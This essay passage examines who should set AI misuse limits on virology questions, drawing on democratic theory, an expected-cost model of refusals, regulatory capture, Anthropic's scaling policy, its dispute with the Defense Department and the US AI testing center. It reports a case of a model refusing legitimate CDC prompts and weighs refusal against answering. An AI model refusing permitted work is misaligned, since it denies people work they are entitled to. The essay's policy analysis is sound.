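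Most people have probably never considered how much delay to vaccines they would accept for a lower risk of attack, so an agency that polled them would mostly collect first reactions. If one party promised universities wider access and another promised stricter limits, people would at least hear the case for each. They might also hear a lot of scaremongering, of the kind Pettit describes in the 1988 US election. Follesdal and Hix concede that debate does not always improve people's opinions, and they accept some delegation where it is needed to build trust. An election also settles many issues at once, so it would probably show little about the public's view of one altered virus. It could show more about the general trade-off between safety and research if the parties disagreed about it.

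They also warn against relying on benevolent rulers whom nobody can remove. Even if today's officials choose well, their successors may not. This objection applies to an agency that legislators cannot control, and at least as strongly to a developer whose founders take safety seriously but may someday retire or sell the company.

### Why knowing more is not enough

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for rule by a minority that claims superior knowledge and virtue. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argues that ruling well requires an understanding of what is good for people, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to act on both. Specialists usually have technical knowledge in only one field. A virologist, for example, has no special training in economics, computer security or ethics.

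Dahl had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in an earlier book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Questions about when to use these weapons, or threaten to, seemed highly technical, and citizens had left many of these questions to specialists. But the specialists had to judge how many deaths were tolerable and which risks were worth taking to prevent something worse, and Dahl saw no reason to think they were better at this than other people.

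Dahl does not oppose consulting experts or letting them make some decisions. A patient relies on a doctor's knowledge, but she chooses the doctor and can refuse treatment or go elsewhere. A people that delegates to an agency on similar terms keeps final control, and Dahl objects when it gives that control up. He puts the burden of proof on the would-be guardians, even though most voters know less than virologists about viruses and no more about ethics. He argues that adults should count as the best judges of their own interests unless someone shows otherwise, and that guardians who judge for them can make serious mistakes or abuse their power without anyone being able to stop them.

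In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, even on moral questions, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. In his view, a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Some scientists think biosecurity specialists exaggerate what AI can do for an attacker, and other people might suspect virologists of being too fond of dangerous experiments. A panel of biosecurity specialists or of virologists would have trouble showing the other group why its judgment should prevail.

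Estlund thinks results matter. He holds that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to reach better decisions than chance would, and because people can accept this without first agreeing on who is wise. He also allows that authority sometimes arises without anyone's consent. After a plane crash, a passenger may have a duty to follow a flight attendant's orders to help the injured, even if he would rather not. An agency that ordered a developer to shut off a model during an attack might have authority of this kind. The same reasoning seems harder to apply to a permanent rule about virology questions, because legislators have plenty of time to debate such a rule.

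### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that scientists cannot entirely keep a promise to stick to the facts. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), he pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has few defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

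The same is true when a tester declares a model safe enough to answer questions about a virus. She will sometimes block a harmless model if she demands very strong proof of safety, and sometimes pass a dangerous one if she accepts weaker proof. Her laboratory results don't determine which mistake she should try harder to avoid.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let someone else decide what to do. This division of labour is attractive for misuse limits.

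Suppose that answering a malicious request costs h on average, and refusing a legitimate one costs c. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious. Answering then has an expected cost of p × h, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Refusing is the better choice when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c/(c + h).

In a hypothetical example, two experts study the same kind of virology question and agree that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, but they disagree about how bad it is to help an attacker compared with turning away an honest researcher.

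| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of answering a malicious request, compared with refusing a legitimate one (h/c) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Refuse if p is greater than | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimate of p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Decision | Refuse | Answer |

Among 100,000 such requests, 99,999 are honest and one is malicious. Refusing them all does 99,999c of harm. Answering them all does 1,000,000c of harm by Expert A's valuation and 10,000c by Expert B's. The two experts could agree on all the data and still disagree about what the model should do.

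Experts can estimate the factual part of h, which depends on how much the answer increases an attacker's chance of success and how many people a successful attack would kill. But the ratio also depends on how many months of delayed research are as bad as one death, and on whether to give extra weight to very large disasters. Experts have no comparable method for deciding either.

A legislature could settle how to weigh lives lost in an attack against the harm from slower research, and leave the agency to estimate p and the factual part of h. This would follow Tucker's preferred model of delegation and answer much of Dahl's criticism. It would work well for requests far from the threshold. If a question about how vaccines work is malicious once in a billion times and the answer would barely help an attacker, the agency's estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the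 decision.

Near the threshold, the division of labour starts to break down. Suppose the legislature's weights imply a ratio of 1,000,000, so that the model should refuse if p is above roughly 1 in a million. The agency has two credible estimates of p, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. One official gives the higher estimate a 1% chance of being right. Her weighted average is about 1.1 in a million, so she has the model refuse. A colleague gives it a 0.5% chance, gets an average of about 0.6 in a million and has the model answer. There have been too few attacks to show which of them is right, so an official's hunch decides the matter even though the legislature set the ratio.

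Estimates of h can be just as poor. If an attack would kill a million people, an answer that raises its chance of success by 1 in 1,000 adds 1,000 expected deaths, while one that raises it by 1 in a million adds one. Testers may be unable to tell these cases apart, because success also depends on laboratory work that they cannot safely try.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that p is 1 in 100,000 has already accepted a hypothesis about p. Heather Douglas goes further, arguing in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) that value judgments can enter well before the final conclusion. She describes studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist who calls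 every unclear slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all harmless. Someone who grades a model's answers faces similar choices, because many answers are partly right and might or might not help a novice.

Douglas thinks scientists' values may affect how much evidence they require but must not replace evidence. A legislature could use this distinction by writing down what officials should do when they are unsure. It might tell them to use the most pessimistic estimate that has documented support, or to let a model answer until someone shows a specific danger. The agency could then report the whole range of estimates, at least to a legislative committee, so that its members could see how much of the decision came from the evidence.

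Better policy can also make the disagreement matter less. If vetting reduced the probability of malice among approved researchers to 1 in 10 million, both experts would let the model answer them. Refusing anonymous users would also do less harm if vetting gave honest researchers another way to get their answers. If that harm fell to a twentieth, Expert B's ratio would rise from 10,000 to 200,000, and she would join Expert A in refusing anonymous requests. The two could then agree on a policy while still disagreeing about values, but they would need someone with a right to decide who qualifies as an approved researcher.

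### Capture

The arguments so far concern officials who are trying to serve the public. But a public body can be captured, meaning that it is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Industry often has an advantage because each firm has far more at stake in a rule than each member of the public does. An AI company might spend millions to loosen a limit that drives away customers, while a person whose risk of dying in an epidemic rises very slightly is unlikely even to hear about it.

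In 2024, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on AI policy how companies influenced it in the United States. They published the results in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that stressed some goals too much at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

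- Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. A company can steer attention towards some dangers and away from others before anyone drafts a rule.
- Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13.
- Academic capture came up in 10. Researchers who depend on a company's money or models may be slower to criticize it.
- Information management came up in 9. A developer can choose what to disclose about its models, and outsiders may have no other way to find out.
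- Cultural capture through status came up in 7. Officials may defer to people they admire, without any bribe or promise of a job.
- Media capture also came up in 7.

These interviews are fairly old for such a fast-moving field, and they recorded what experts believed, so they cannot show how often companies changed a decision. But several of these channels of influence would be especially effective on a misuse agency. Its testers would need developers to give them access to unreleased models, and many of the people who understand the models have worked for the developers or could earn more by joining them. Officials could adopt a company's view of the problem while sincerely trying to protect the public.

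Scholars disagree about whether independence makes capture more or less likely. Moravcsik thinks that narrow interests capture elections more easily than they capture insulated officials. Follesdal and Hix think independent regulators are "highly prone to capture" because the firms they regulate lobby them heavily. They add that a system with many veto points lets a well-organized minority, such as the US gun lobby, block popular laws. Pressure can also come through ministers. Majone recounts that the first head of Britain's water pollution regulator, the National Rivers Authority, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed the authority to go easy on a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Independence would have helped against the minister, but the firm could still have lobbied the authority directly.

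A more recent charge is that AI companies shaped public standards before there was any agency to capture. The blog Vizierprime argued in 2026 that governments in the United States, Britain and the EU had adopted the vocabulary of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In that policy, Anthropic sets thresholds for capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require, and it decides whether its own models have reached those thresholds. The blog argues that if governments build their standards on the same thresholds, a private company will have defined what public authorities ask for.

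The evidence for this is weak. Similar words don't show who copied whom, and the blog's notes suggest influence in both directions. Anthropic wrote in a later version of the policy that it had designed the policy in the spirit of British, European and American proposals. The White House announced the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first version, so the policy cannot have been the source of those commitments. Companies did take part in earlier discussions, though, and may have shaped the commitments that way. Better evidence would be a public body that adopted a company's threshold even though test results supported a different one.

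Other events that the blog describes are also hard to fit into a simple story of capture. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of its models. The company refused, and the government cancelled their arrangement and declared the company a supply-chain risk. This shows that a government can be hostile to a company whose vocabulary it supposedly adopted, although the dispute was not about what the public may ask a model. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. It may believe that regulation would make people safer, or it may want rules that it already meets and its rivals do not.

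Even a captured agency could be better than leaving each company to choose for itself. In another example with invented figures, four developers block 90% of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 20%, so an attacker will go to the fifth. If industry pressure leads a regulator to require only 60%, the rule is weaker than what most of the industry already does, but it still makes the fifth developer block more. The public is safer as long as the other four do not relax their own limits to 60%. They might if meeting the official standard also protected them from lawsuits, or if the law stopped states from demanding more. Even then, the attacker would face a limit of 60% instead of 20%, but raising it further would be harder.

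A captured regulator compares less favorably when every developer was already careful. If all five blocked 90% and the regulator declared 60% sufficient, competition might lead them to block only 60%. A captured agency could also protect the largest developer by demanding tests that only it can afford. Smaller firms would leave the market, and a researcher whom the remaining models refused would have fewer alternatives.

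A captured agency also loses legitimacy, even if its limit is good, because its officials, like the lawmakers in Cordelli's example, are then carrying out a developer's will and not the public's. But the public has a way to repair an agency that it doesn't have with a company. Moravcsik says that European officials' handling of mad cow disease followed a pattern common in democracies, in which industry captured some of the bureaucracies, a crisis exposed the capture, and governments then reformed the system. With engineered pathogens, though, that crisis might be the disaster the agency existed to prevent. Legislators would need to look for signs of capture earlier, for example by having testers with no ties to the industry repeat some of the agency's evaluations.

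## What AI companies can claim for their own lines

A developer that publishes its rules, accepts outside review and asks the public for advice has a better case for the democratic legitimacy of its misuse limits than one that does none of these things.

### Ownership and the right to refuse

A company can claim that it owns the model and may decide what to sell. In a court brief, the free-speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies made a constitutional version of this claim, arguing that the US First Amendment covers a developer's design choices, including its model's safeguards. If courts agreed, a government order to make a model answer virology questions might face the same objection as an order telling a newspaper what to print.

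But such a right would seem to protect careless developers as well as careful ones, since leaving out most safeguards is also a design choice. The right may protect a company's line from the government, but that is no reason to think the line is well placed.

Companies can add that customers who dislike their terms may go elsewhere. This does nothing for the victims of an attack, and the argument is awkward even for customers, because an attacker can switch to the same rival models as an honest virologist. If the virologist can easily get her answer from one of them, the refusal barely inconveniences her but protects hardly anyone. If she can't, the refusal may protect people, but she had no real choice about the company's terms.

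*Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2025 position paper by Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, argues that the moral case for a company to hand a decision to the public is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when they cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the cost of a democratic process. A limit on help with pathogens clearly meets the first two conditions and probably the third. The paper's examples include the safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet before release.

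### Rules that their author can rewrite

Companies also publish rules for themselves. Some, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, describe how a model should behave. Others, often called frontier safety policies, state which safeguards are required for which dangerous capabilities. Publishing these rules adds some throughput legitimacy, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised.

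Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of these. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's measures kept the risk acceptable.

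These commitments seem to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed more accurate classifiers, which automatically filter requests and answers, to comply with its own rules on chemical and biological weapons. It activated those safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but its filters later flagged the chikungunya request.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier pledge to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress towards these goals, but does not call them "hard commitments".

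Anthropic explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly in an anti-regulatory climate, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and a regulator with the same evidence would have been just as uncertain.

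These are serious reasons, and a promise that one company cannot keep protects nobody. But Anthropic made the promise, judged that circumstances had changed, and released itself. People who had relied on the pledge could neither vote on the decision nor appeal it. Anthropic explained the new structure at length in its announcement but didn't mention that it had dropped the pledge to pause. A legislature can also repeal a safety law, but its members have to vote on the repeal, and voters can remove them for it.

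The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision may well suit a technology that changes this fast, but it also means that a virologist, or a potential victim of an attack, cannot count on the current rule lasting through the summer.

Legislatures have started to make a few of the decisions about misuse limits. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company under such a rule must have a framework, but it still largely decides how much risk the framework allows, unless the law also sets a standard for that.

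### Trustees and reviewers

Anthropic has also tried to reduce its investors' control over its decisions. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. They could appoint directors who would keep a strict virology line even if the company lost customers as a result. This partly answers Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework. But the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Voters have no more say than before, and the trustees resemble Dahl's guardians, though with fewer powers.

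Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in certain circumstances outside experts, who see the report with few or no redactions, must review it publicly. However, Anthropic appoints the reviewers and wrote the rule on when it needs them. In February 2026 it said that its current models did not yet require a review, although it was running pilots. Reviewers who want to be appointed again have some reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes a review can choose someone else next time.

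The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a different kind of check on the military versions of Claude. The Defense Department and outside cloud providers tested each new model before anyone could use it in operations. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The department could decline to use a model that failed, but people who might die in an attack have no tester who can reject a model on their behalf. A regulator could fill that role, while a safety institute without power over releases would be closer to Anthropic's reviewers.

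### Consulting the public and letting it decide

Several companies have asked ordinary people what their models should do. In 2023 Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded the results and trained a research model on them. It reported that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about equally well on language and math tests.

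The exercise had a much smaller effect on the product. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a model it released. That clause concerned respect for people with disabilities, so the public gained no visible influence over how the model handles requests for help with weapons.

OpenAI began its "democratic inputs to AI" programme in the same year by giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting people about AI. The grants paid for prototypes and did not commit OpenAI to follow anyone's conclusions. In its collective alignment work, published in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests. It found that their rankings broadly agreed with its Model Spec, then changed some passages and declined to change others. Outsiders therefore had some effect on the rules of a product in use, but OpenAI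 chose the questions and decided which disagreements mattered.

Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels framework to distinguish this kind of consultation from a real transfer of power. They illustrate it with rules on persuasion by AI, whereas this section applies it to a line on virology.

| Level | Who has the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | Staff write the rule on virology questions |
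| L1 | A public process informs the company | A citizens' panel says how much delay to research it would accept, and staff interpret the answer |
| L2 | The public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | The panel writes the rule, and the company may reject it only through the agreed procedure |
| L3 | The result binds the company if it is feasible and within the panel's remit | The company must adopt the rule even if it loses customers |
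| L4 | Binding processes start automatically under conditions set in advance | A new panel meets whenever a model passes a certain score on a virology test |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | They can reopen the question or change how panels work without the company's permission |

They rate Collective Constitutional AI as arguably L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same participants by setting rules in advance for editing or rejecting their principles. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made it L3. The number of people consulted doesn't affect the level, so a company could survey a million users and remain at L1 if it was free to ignore their answers.

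A high level alone does not make a process democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at L4, but it was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they are at L1 because they only inform the company.

The framework therefore also covers whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can resist manipulation, and whether the company can bind itself legally and technically. Each of these would be hard to achieve for misuse limits. A panel might need to see evidence that would help an attacker, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence what it heard. A panel of Americans would also be deciding for users and potential victims in other countries. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company can bind itself to a bad decision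 by giving power to a poor process. Even a good panel would bind only the company that had agreed to it.

The framework is meant for regulators as well as companies. An agency that asks for comments and then does what it had already planned is only consulting the public, as OpenAI was. A company at L3 could give ordinary people more direct influence over a virology line than such an agency would. The agency's advantage is that elected legislators can overrule it, while a company may be able to abolish its panel unless a contract or law prevents it.

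### When an elected government objected

Company leaders do not necessarily claim a right to make these decisions. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei replied that no one had. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, and gave this as a reason for supporting regulation.

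An unelected executive can still argue that somebody has to draw a line until the public's representatives do, and that having no line would also be a choice. This may be the best claim a company has, but it is temporary, because it suggests that the company should give way once a legitimate public authority decides. In early 2026, the Trump administration insisted that Anthropic do so.

The disputed restrictions were terms in Anthropic's contract that prohibited the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. They limited what a government could do with a product it had bought, whereas limits on catastrophic misuse mainly concern members of the public who might cause mass harm. The terms already let the department use Claude in some ways that ordinary customers could not,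 including for offensive cyber operations.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

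Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what soldiers may do, and a company that adds its own prohibitions puts its judgment above theirs.

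Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, conceded that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He accepted that it could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. But he argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also wrote that AI could assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from records the government can already buy without a warrant, and that this kind of surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

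These two arguments differ in strength. Anthropic knew a lot about how its models failed, so it had good standing to warn that they were unfit to select and attack targets. A crane maker can likewise refuse to supply a crane for lifting people. But the department could reply that, once it has heard the warning, how much unreliability to accept in war is a choice about risk that belongs to people accountable to voters.

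Amodei's objection to surveillance was more political, since he thought the law allowed something that it should forbid. Legislators could have forbidden it and had not, so a company that refuses to allow it has a weak democratic claim. But a government that watches its own citizens on a vast scale can intimidate its opponents and so weaken the elections that give it authority. The case for a private company resisting is therefore stronger here than when a government asks it to answer fewer questions about viruses.

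The president's election also did not give him or Hegseth unlimited authority over the company. Congress had set conditions on the power to exclude suppliers. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Hegseth had misused one of the statutes he relied on, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its terms or reach a model once the department had deployed it. She also noted that a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The department remained free to choose a different supplier.

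A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, by two votes to one, under another statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California case was decided under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the order was issued because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

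The government therefore cannot enforce the first designation, but the second remains in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

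Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence closer to misuse limits, Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California order describes an incident of this kind in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the judge saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome. But The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, under the appeals court's broad reading of the law, the government could exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. That might include a developer whose limits on virology hindered the military's own biodefence research, and the official who excluded it would not first have to show that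 the limits were too strict for everyone else.

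## The record of the US testing center

In 2023, under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US center that tests AI models inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards and writes technical guidance for industry. The center cannot tell a company what its models must refuse. Because Congress did not create the center, any authority it has from voters comes through the president and the commerce secretary he appoints.

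Companies cooperated with the center voluntarily from the beginning. Under Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News in November 2026. The Trump administration kept the office but dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. The office's latest name fits an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* explains that the order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

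Two administrations could reshape the center in this way because no statute defined its purpose. A bill summarized by American Action Forum would direct NIST to establish the center, define technical measures of AI safety and standardize red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### What the center may do

In May 2026 the center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after public release and do related research. The center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the administration's AI Action Plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

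Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. A tester can ask such a version why an altered virus will not grow, and learn what the model could tell an attacker who got past its refusals. This helps the developer decide where refusals matter. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A reviewer hired by a company would struggle to get the same access to secret information about likely attackers.

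The center does a lot of measurement and can help estimate risk, but it does not decide how much risk is acceptable or enforce a limit. Its announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". If a test went badly, the center could warn the developer and inform other officials, but it could not stop the release on its own authority. The developer would decide whether to change its own misuse limits.

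Lutnick also made the center the industry's main government contact for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. Companies need such a contact, and testers learn a lot by working with developers. But the center depends on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. The best evidence that it doesn't go easy on them would be a series of published reports, including some that a developer disliked.

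### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions cover only what models can do in cyberspace, so they have no bearing on virology. Several departments had 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
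2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

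The order does not name the center. It mentions the director of NIST only as someone through whom the commerce secretary gives advice. It states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can decline to take part without violating the order, and one that takes part can still release its model after the government's 30 days.

The choice of trusted partners comes closest to setting a misuse limit, because it determines who can use a powerful hacking tool while everyone else waits. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need AI models for their defence. Involving public officials in this choice could be more democratic than leaving it to the developer, if people could find out how the officials decided.

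The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess who is eligible. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The order creates no enforceable right against the government, so a hospital that failed to become a partner could not rely on it in court.

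The Federation proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for partners, and government officials would still make the final decision. The checks would add time and cost, but they would make mistakes easier to find. They would not give legislators or the public any part in choosing the threshold.

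A White House official said in early August that the framework was ready by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, the Federation found no public definition of a covered model.

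Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on those tests. It is harder to see why the criteria for trusted partners or the steps in the procedure need the same protection.

### A small office near the White House

The center had trouble keeping a director in 2026. One lost the job within days of being hired in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. According to the AP, the center's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

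The center also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress started asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a separate report, by the news site The Information, that is consistent with their account. The Information cited a White House official who said the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office,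 and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

According to the same report, a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, or around April. These accounts all come from unnamed officials, and they differ on whether staff would move or only report. Together, they make it fairly likely that the White House directs some of the center's work.

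Critics worry that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. A tester who knows her superiors want faster releases may hesitate to report that a model gives dangerous help with biology. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the AP that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion and makes privacy and civil rights secondary.

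Others think the change could help, because an office with little money and no permanent head is easy to ignore, and people close to the president might get it more attention and a larger budget. The White House official cited by The Information gave the administration's struggle to coordinate with the Commerce Department as a reason for the move.

It is not yet clear which reading is right. The center had stopped publishing before anyone reported the plan to move its officials, so the move cannot explain the silence, although Lutnick's earlier invitation might. A bigger budget and a return to publishing would support the hopeful reading. The critics would have a much stronger case if the center stayed silent while the White House cited its tests to reassure the public.

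### Is presidential control a democratic gain?

Voters elect the president but not the center's staff, so tighter presidential control may seem to make the center more democratic. The US Supreme Court accepted a constitutional argument of this kind in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 law let the president remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). It overruled nearly everything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for such commissions' independence.

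Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that officials like the commissioners "exercise the president's power, not their own", and so must answer to him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that Congress may limit the reasons for removing such officials, and that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

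Sotomayor's objection matters for democracy as well as for constitutional law. Voters also elect Congress, and Congress had decided that commissioners should be able to apply the statute without fearing for their jobs. When the president can dismiss officials for applying a law in a way he dislikes, he gains control at the expense of the legislators who passed it. The two branches may soon want different things from the center. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

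The democratic gain from moving the center closer to the White House is small even in principle, because the president already controlled it through Lutnick. Voters can also hold a president responsible only for what they can trace to him. Suppose testers found that a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and the White House told them to drop the matter. If staff report informally and publish nothing, voters would not learn of the finding or the instruction. Presidential control would look much more democratic if a named official gave written instructions and the center published its main findings.

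The center had no removal protection to lose, so *Slaughter* matters more for a future regulator. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* says the decision will likely reach more than two dozen agencies, with the Federal Reserve treated as a separate case. Congress could once have let a commission set misuse limits without the president being able to dismiss its members over a single decision. It probably can't now if the commission makes or enforces binding rules.

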